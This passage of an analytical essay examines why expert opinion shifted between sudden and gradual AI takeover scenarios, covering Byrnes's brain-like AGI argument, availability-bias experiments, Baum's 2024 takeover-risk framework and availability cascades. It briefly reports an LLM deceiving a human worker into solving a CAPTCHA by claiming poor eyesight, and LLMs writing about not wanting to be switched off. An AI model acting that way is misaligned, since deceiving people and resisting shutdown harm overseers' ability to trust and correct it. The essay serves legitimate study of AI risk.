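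Byrnes also thinks LLMs are a special case, because imitating human writing gets them to roughly human level quickly but makes them slow to go beyond it. He expects an AI that worked like a brain to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did. It would take a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled person, but very little more to go far beyond it. Until it matched skilled people, the new method would attract little money or attention, because LLMs could already do whatever its early versions could.

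Byrnes thought that once the new kind of AI did anything impressive, researchers would need roughly zero to 30 person-years to reach superintelligence. Even at the upper figure, a team of 15 could do it in two years. By his account, *AI 2027* assumes millions of person-years for the same step. He also guessed that the AI could learn from scratch on something like one gaming graphics card, with less than a thousandth of the computing power that went into the leading LLMs of 2022. Tens of thousands of people around the world could then build one, and governments that monitored large data centres would probably miss it.

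In Bostrom's formula, this takeoff is fast because recalcitrance is low, even if nobody increases the design effort. Self-improvement could shorten it further, but Byrnes doesn't think it matters much, because an AI good enough to do excellent AI research would already be extremely capable at everything else. He therefore keeps the speed and the small team of the 2008 scenario, but not self-improvement as the central mechanism.

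One objection is that if such a profitable algorithm existed, somebody would have found it by now. Byrnes accepts that technologies with huge profit potential rarely arrive this way, but he offers Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases as counterexamples, since people could have invented both years earlier. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that remains unsolved despite a $1 million prize, though its proof might turn out to be short. These examples show that people can overlook something simple for a long time. They are weaker evidence about AI, because nobody was investing in suitcase design on the scale of the hundreds of billions of dollars spent on AI.

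A gradualist would also say that developers can make an AI bigger, run it faster or run more copies of it long before it reaches human level, and so get useful work out of a flawed system. Byrnes replies that a gradual takeoff needs some obstacle that lets the system do impressive things but keeps it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of research, and he can't think of one. He admits that there could be thousands of small obstacles instead, but considers this unlikely because he thinks the core of intelligence is fairly simple.

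Readers disputed that premise. One doubted that the brain is simple and suggested that parts of its algorithm might lie outside the genes. Another noted that several quite different neural network designs perform about as well as the transformer but no better, which suggests that size matters more than clever design. Someone answered that the designs might share a weakness because they all belong to the same general approach. The graphics card also seemed too small. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, and at one byte each they would fill 100 terabytes, about 3,000 times the memory of a 32-gigabyte card. But nobody knows whether a connection is worth one byte, so this calculation is inconclusive.

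Byrnes's claim about algorithms is hard to check, because it depends on his opinions about what the cortex computes. He doesn't know when anyone will find the algorithm, but usually guesses 5 to 25 years. His claim about his colleagues is easier to check, because some of them replied.

### Whether gradual takeoff depends on LLMs

The safety researcher who thought the investment boom favoured gradual takeoff by 2 to 1 said that his view didn't depend much on LLMs becoming superintelligent. If AGI arrived before 2035, he thought there was about a 65 percent chance that it would come from scaling up LLMs until they could automate AI research. He very tentatively put the chance of LLMs reaching superintelligence in the same way at only about 30 percent. He still expected a takeoff lasting roughly six months to a few years, with some chance of about a decade.

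His main reasons, that computing power drives progress and that a poor version of a technology usually comes before a good one, would apply to other methods too. He treats LLMs as evidence about machine learning more widely. If huge amounts of computing power drove progress in one method, whoever first makes the next one work will probably need a lot of it too. Another commenter thought this gave LLMs too much weight, because they do best on tasks that don't require keeping track of much over a long time, and a new method might be better at keeping track. But this commenter still expected the new abilities to work badly at first and improve gradually.

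The researcher also explained how he could be wrong. He estimated that ten times as much effective computing power currently improves an LLM by about one standard deviation of human performance. One standard deviation on an IQ test is 15 points, so going from 100 to 160 is four standard deviations and would take 10,000 times as much effective computing power at this rate. He could easily imagine that, around the time of AGI, each tenfold increase would be worth four to six standard deviations instead. A single tenfold increase could then take AI across most of the human range within months, or perhaps weeks.

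This reply weakens Byrnes's diagnosis because it comes from someone who doubts that LLMs will reach superintelligence by themselves and still finds a sudden takeover by a small team improbable. But he is one person, and he had clearly thought about the subject more than most. Another reader defended the link between LLMs and imminent AGI, arguing that the success of LLMs was the only reason anyone expected AGI soon, so if LLMs fail, the brain-like algorithm could still be many decades away.

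Another reply was that cheaper computing has made a new method more likely. One commenter estimated that a training run using about as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime cost roughly $200,000, and would cost $30,000 in five years. Many more people can therefore afford to try new ideas at that scale. This supports Byrnes for a reason unrelated to LLMs.

The two sides also disagree about whether years of ordinary AI would make the world safer. Christiano has suggested that well-behaved AI could use up what he and Yudkowsky call "free energy", opportunities a hostile AI could exploit to grow, such as badly protected computers. Byrnes answers that a much smarter AI would find opportunities that weaker ones had missed. One reader thought a world already full of moderately competent hacking programs might at least have built better defences.

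### Experiments on imagination and probability

Chatbots could have made one kind of takeover seem less likely by making it harder to picture, but only if people treat that difficulty as a sign that the event is unlikely. Psychologists have found that people do this in other settings. In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) asked 152 people whether each of five letters, K, L, N, R and V, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of the letters. It is easier to think of words that start with K than of words with K in third place. In a related version of the experiment, offering money for accurate answers made no difference.

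Another of their experiments could matter for how people imagine takeoff. They gave people five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and gave another group the same numbers in ascending order. The median estimates were 2,250 and 512, and the correct answer is 40,320. People multiplied the first few numbers and guessed the rest from there, which greatly underestimates something that grows faster and faster. Someone who imagines the first few rounds of AI improving itself might make the same mistake. This bias would make gradual takeoff seem more likely, and people would have had it long before chatbots.

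The mistakes also affect judgements about real dangers. For *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues made 106 pairs from 41 causes of death and asked 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a well-informed civic group, which cause in each pair killed more Americans. Strokes killed 85 percent more people than all accidents combined, but only 20 percent of the students and 23 percent of the League members chose strokes. The students also thought that tornadoes killed more people than asthma, which in fact killed about 20 times as many.

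Lichtenstein and her colleagues then read a local newspaper for 184 days. Homicide killed 23 percent fewer people than suicide, but the newspaper reported 9.6 times as many homicide deaths and gave them 15 times as much space. It reported no deaths from diabetes. News coverage doesn't fully explain people's errors, because they also tended to overestimate rare causes in general and underestimate common ones. When the experimenters described these biases and asked people to avoid them, people couldn't.

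This last result matters because the people who debated takeoff knew about the bias. An early LessWrong essay, *Availability*, uses the same study of causes of death to explain it. If the instructions didn't help in 1978, reading an essay may not have helped much either.

Imagining an event can be enough to make it seem more likely. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) studied 97 undergraduates before the 1976 American presidential election. He had students picture a particular candidate winning, but they learned nothing new about the candidates. Earlier studies had found that people consider an event more likely after explaining how it might happen, perhaps because they have thought of new causes. Carroll suspected that making the event easier to imagine was enough, and his two experiments supported this, according to OpenJDM's page *The Availability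 Heuristic*.

Ease of recall can also matter more than the number of examples recalled. In a later experiment, people asked to recall twelve occasions when they had been assertive rated themselves as less assertive than people asked to recall twelve when they had been unassertive. Finding twelve examples was hard, and they apparently took the difficulty as a sign that they weren't very assertive. The effect disappeared when the experimenters gave them another explanation for the difficulty. So a person who tries to work out in detail how an AI could take over the world, and gets stuck, might conclude that it couldn't, even though the AI would be the one making the plan.

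None of these experiments was about AI. Most concern things people can count, such as words and deaths, and Tversky and Kahneman were speculating when they extended the idea to events without precedent. They suggested that people judge such an event by making up a story that leads to it, and consider it unlikely if no good story comes to mind. Their example was a study of people living on flood plains, who seemed unable to worry about any flood bigger than the ones they had seen. Nobody has seen an AI takeover either, so the analogy is fair, but it isn't direct evidence of how people judge AI scenarios.

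An experiment on beliefs about AI takeover would have to separate the effect of imagining a scenario from the effect of new information, because people who spend a week with a chatbot also learn about AI. Researchers could follow Carroll and ask half of the participants to picture a single AI seizing power in a week, and the other half to picture thousands of AI systems gradually taking over the economy, without giving either group any facts. If each group then gave a higher probability to the scenario it had pictured, the difference would show how much salience can affect such estimates. Specialists would be harder to test, since they are few and have already spent years imagining both scenarios.

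### What a chatbot makes easy to imagine

Millions of people can use ChatGPT at the same time, so it is natural to picture AI as a crowd. This is evidence that developers can run very many copies of a trained model, but not that the copies would have different goals, since they all come from the same trained network. A million copies that have the same goals and can coordinate would be closer to a single AI than to a society of rivals. Better evidence for a world with many AIs is that several companies have models of similar strength, which people don't see if they use only one app.

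Chatbots also talk like people, which makes it easy to imagine that AI has roughly human abilities. Their fluency shows that machines can master language and follow ordinary instructions, which counted against some older fears about AI that takes every request literally. But chatbots sound human because they learned from human writing. A model can write like a friendly office worker while knowing far more medicine than any doctor and failing at something a child can do. Its tone is therefore a poor guide to how capable it is or how quickly it might improve.

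Chatbots may have misled people most by giving the impression that AI doesn't want anything. A chatbot answers a question and stops because companies built it that way, and this doesn't look like a plan to take over the world. Since 2025, companies have also put similar models into agents that work towards a goal for hours, so people who concluded that LLMs can't pursue goals were judging them only as chatbots. Even with agents, people see only the goal a user has set, while the older takeover scenario is about goals that nobody can see.

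Other things people noticed are much better evidence. They saw new versions arrive every few months, each somewhat better than the last, and read about the cost of the data centres. These observations bear directly on whether progress is continuous and who can afford to take part. So a person can have both good and bad reasons for the same opinion, and may not know which ones led them to it.

### Judging takeover by the system at hand

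Baum (2024), in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, is a careful example of reasoning from the AI that exists. Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, described LLMs as arguably the first real AI systems to make people worry about takeover. He listed the characteristics that earlier writers thought an AI would need, and compared them with what LLMs could do. He summed up the risk as:

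Risk = probability that the AI could take over × probability of a catastrophic takeover, given that it could

The probability that a model is capable of takeover depends on six abilities, and the probability that a capable model would cause a catastrophic takeover depends on whether it has dangerous goals. If the first is 1 percent and the second is 50 percent, the risk is 0.5 percent. Baum didn't put numbers into the formula, because he thought too little was known.

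| Characteristic | What Baum found in the LLMs of 2023 and early 2024 |
|---|---|
| Improving its own intelligence | Possible in narrow areas such as coding problems, while people drove the main advances |
| Strategic planning | Poor |
| Manipulating people | Some ability, including deception |
| Hacking | Useful as a tool for human hackers |
| Research on new technology | Useful as a tool for human scientists |
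| Economic productivity | Promising, but unreliable and expensive for the companies |
| Dangerous goals | Unclear |

In one of Baum's examples, GPT-4 struggled to write a sentence that still made sense with its words in reverse order, and offered "We need both to survive". In another, an LLM persuaded a human worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep out robots by claiming to have poor eyesight. LLMs had also produced text about not wanting to be switched off. But Baum pointed out that they might just have been copying what people write about AI, which makes it hard to tell whether a model has goals.

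Baum concluded that the LLMs of the time had a low, perhaps very low, chance of being able to take over. That was reasonable for those models, but parts of his assessment are now out of date. He considered planning their most important weakness, and METR's measurements show that agents can now complete much longer tasks. Baum had recommended watching for this kind of change, so anyone who accepted his method should have raised their estimate since, though someone who still pictures the chatbot of 2023 would not have.

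Baum's paper also complicates the idea that LLMs pushed the older scenario out of people's minds. He wrote LLM versions of both a rapid takeover by a single AI and a gradual takeover by many. In the rapid one, an LLM turns the whole world into a giant factory for choosing the next piece of text. In the gradual one, companies hand over more and more of the economy to LLMs until people can't take it back. He took the six abilities from Bostrom's account of a rapid takeover, so chatbots led him to test the older scenario against real systems. A reader might well find the text factory sillier than the automated companies, but that reaction would be weak evidence about which was more likely.

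The method can only assess the kinds of AI that already exist. Baum drew a rough curve on which the risk rises as LLMs get bigger and then levels off, and wrote that if they can't take over by then, they never will. He thought it quite possible that they never will, since experts disagree about whether deep learning can produce every kind of intelligence. Byrnes would agree about LLMs but still expect a catastrophe, because he thinks the danger comes from a different algorithm. Baum did recommend studying AI systems that combine LLMs with other parts, which would partly address this limit.

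### Availability cascades

Salience can also spread from person to person. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and the law professor Cass Sunstein described an availability cascade, in which a belief seems more plausible the more people talk about it, and people talk about it more because it seems plausible. Some people adopt the belief because those around them appear to hold it and may know something they don't. Others go along with it in public to be accepted. Activists, whom Kuran and Sunstein call availability entrepreneurs, can start a cascade deliberately.

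Researchers' estimates of sudden takeover could fall a lot even if nobody learned anything new about how AI develops. Suppose that 20 researchers each privately give the scenario a 20 percent chance. Five of them start working on LLMs and stop mentioning the scenario. The other 15 notice the silence, guess that their colleagues now put the chance at 5 percent, and lower their own estimates to 10. A few joke about the scenario, and the rest don't defend it because they don't want to look foolish. New researchers hear only the jokes and start at 2 percent.

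If something like this happened after ChatGPT, people lowered their estimates because of what others seemed to think, and at least some hid their doubts. Byrnes says that safety researchers laugh at the old scenario, which fits the second condition. One of his readers described a "consensus" that LLMs had falsified the views of Yudkowsky and Bostrom, and pointed out that people can simply dispute it. People who treat a claim as settled without remembering the argument for it may well be relying on one another.

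But the evidence for a cascade is thin. Byrnes published his unpopular view at length, and readers thanked him and argued with the details. Yudkowsky and Soares published a book, and some of the safety experts interviewed in 2024 still called a hard takeoff likely. Most respondents to the 2020 survey had already lowered their estimates for the older scenario, so a cascade that began with ChatGPT can't explain their change. Testing for a cascade would require privately asking specialists for their own estimates and for their guesses of their colleagues' estimates. If nearly everyone guessed too low, people would be overestimating the consensus against the older scenario.

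It is also unclear who would have started such a cascade. After ChatGPT, campaigners talked about AI takeover much more and connected it with LLMs. Baum cites a 2023 open letter that asked for a pause in training anything more powerful than GPT-4, and notes that the subject came up at a White House press conference. Some critics thought AI companies encouraged these fears to make their products seem more impressive. Baum considers this plausible but points out that corporations have usually played down the risks of their products. Any cascade that began in 2023 would probably have made people more afraid of AI takeover in general, even if it changed the kind they imagined.

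Cascades can spread true beliefs as well as false ones, and Kuran and Sunstein accept that the campaigns behind them sometimes do good. They proposed protecting officials from public pressure and setting up a public scientific database. AI Impacts' list of arguments for and against a sudden jump works like a small version of that database, because newcomers can look up arguments that have gone out of fashion.

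In *Precautions against What?* (2005), Sunstein argued that availability helps explain why groups and even nations disagree about risks, especially when it combines with cascades and with group polarization, the tendency of like-minded people to become more extreme as they talk to one another. People who train LLMs and people who came to the subject through *Superintelligence* probably find different takeovers easy to picture. Disagreement between them is therefore weak evidence that only one group has been following the data.

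### Whether vivid stories had inflated the older scenario

The same psychology could have made people overestimate the likelihood of sudden takeover in the first place. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people imagine the future of something complicated through simple stories in which a few things change and everything else stays the same. Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario, with its single AI project in an otherwise ordinary economy, fits that description. A story with one main character is also easier to remember than one about labour markets, tax revenue and competing companies.

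They also thought that a compelling story makes it harder to come up with others, particularly ones that end differently. That may describe AI safety before about 2018, when the older scenario was the only one anyone had worked out in detail. Extreme outcomes can also seem more likely because people keep thinking about them, and many readers would have noticed that nuclear war seemed more likely just after they had seen a film about it. During the 1970s debate about recombinant DNA, in which scientists combine genes from different organisms, the scariest scenarios got the most publicity, and by one account many people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical.

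If this is what happened, some of the later decline was a correction. The timing fits fairly well, since much of the decline came before chatbots, while other scenarios were appearing. But the stories could have affected at most a small group, because AI researchers in general never expected a fast takeoff. They either hadn't read the stories or hadn't found them convincing.

There is also a bias in the other direction. The people on the flood plains could imagine only floods like the ones they remembered, and nobody remembers an AI takeover. Most people have long experience with technologies that arrived over decades and left them in charge. If the gradual scenario is easier to believe because it resembles industrialisation, that advantage doesn't come from evidence about AI. The older fast-takeoff scenario may also be getting easier to imagine again, as self-improvement has returned to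 the news through company plans. None of this shows what an unbiased estimate would have been.

### Studying the systems that exist

A more innocent explanation for the shift in what people write about is that researchers can now study LLMs. Two of the experts interviewed in 2024 gave this as their reason for concentrating on them. Before LLMs, work on takeover was mostly theoretical, because nobody had an AI that could plausibly be an early version of the dangerous kind. Now researchers can train a model to deceive people, check whether their safety methods catch it, and publish the result within months. They can't run such experiments on an algorithm that nobody has found. Baum warned against simply asking experts about AI that doesn't exist yet, since on some questions nobody is an expert.

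A researcher could therefore spend all her time on LLMs and still think Byrnes might be right. Suppose she gives a brain-like takeover a 20 percent chance and one that involves LLMs 60 percent. If a year of work on LLMs would make an LLM takeover 1 percent less likely, and a year of thinking about an unknown algorithm would make a brain-like takeover 0.1 percent less likely, LLMs are by far the better use of her time. The researcher who replied to Byrnes described his own work in these terms. He said that most of it assumed only that developers would train the AI and that takeoff would be relatively slow.

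This explains the 20 posts on the Alignment Forum better than a widespread failure of imagination does. It doesn't explain why people would laugh at the older scenario, if Byrnes is right that they do, or why they would plan everything else around LLMs. A government that monitors only large data centres, for instance, is assuming that dangerous AI will need one, regardless of what its advisers study.

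Byrnes also thinks that researchers can prepare for a different kind of AI now. If it will work like a brain, they can study brains, as he does. He considers this urgent because he expects takeoff to last two years at most, which might leave very little time to experiment on a brain-like AI once one exists. The innocent explanation is therefore a good reason for most researchers to work on LLMs, but a weaker reason for all of them to.

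Over time, a shift in attention can also change what people believe. Researchers who entered the field after 2022 mostly learned what mattered from what others were publishing, and nearly all of it was about LLMs. They could easily conclude that researchers had rejected the older scenario, when some of the people they were reading had only stopped writing about it.
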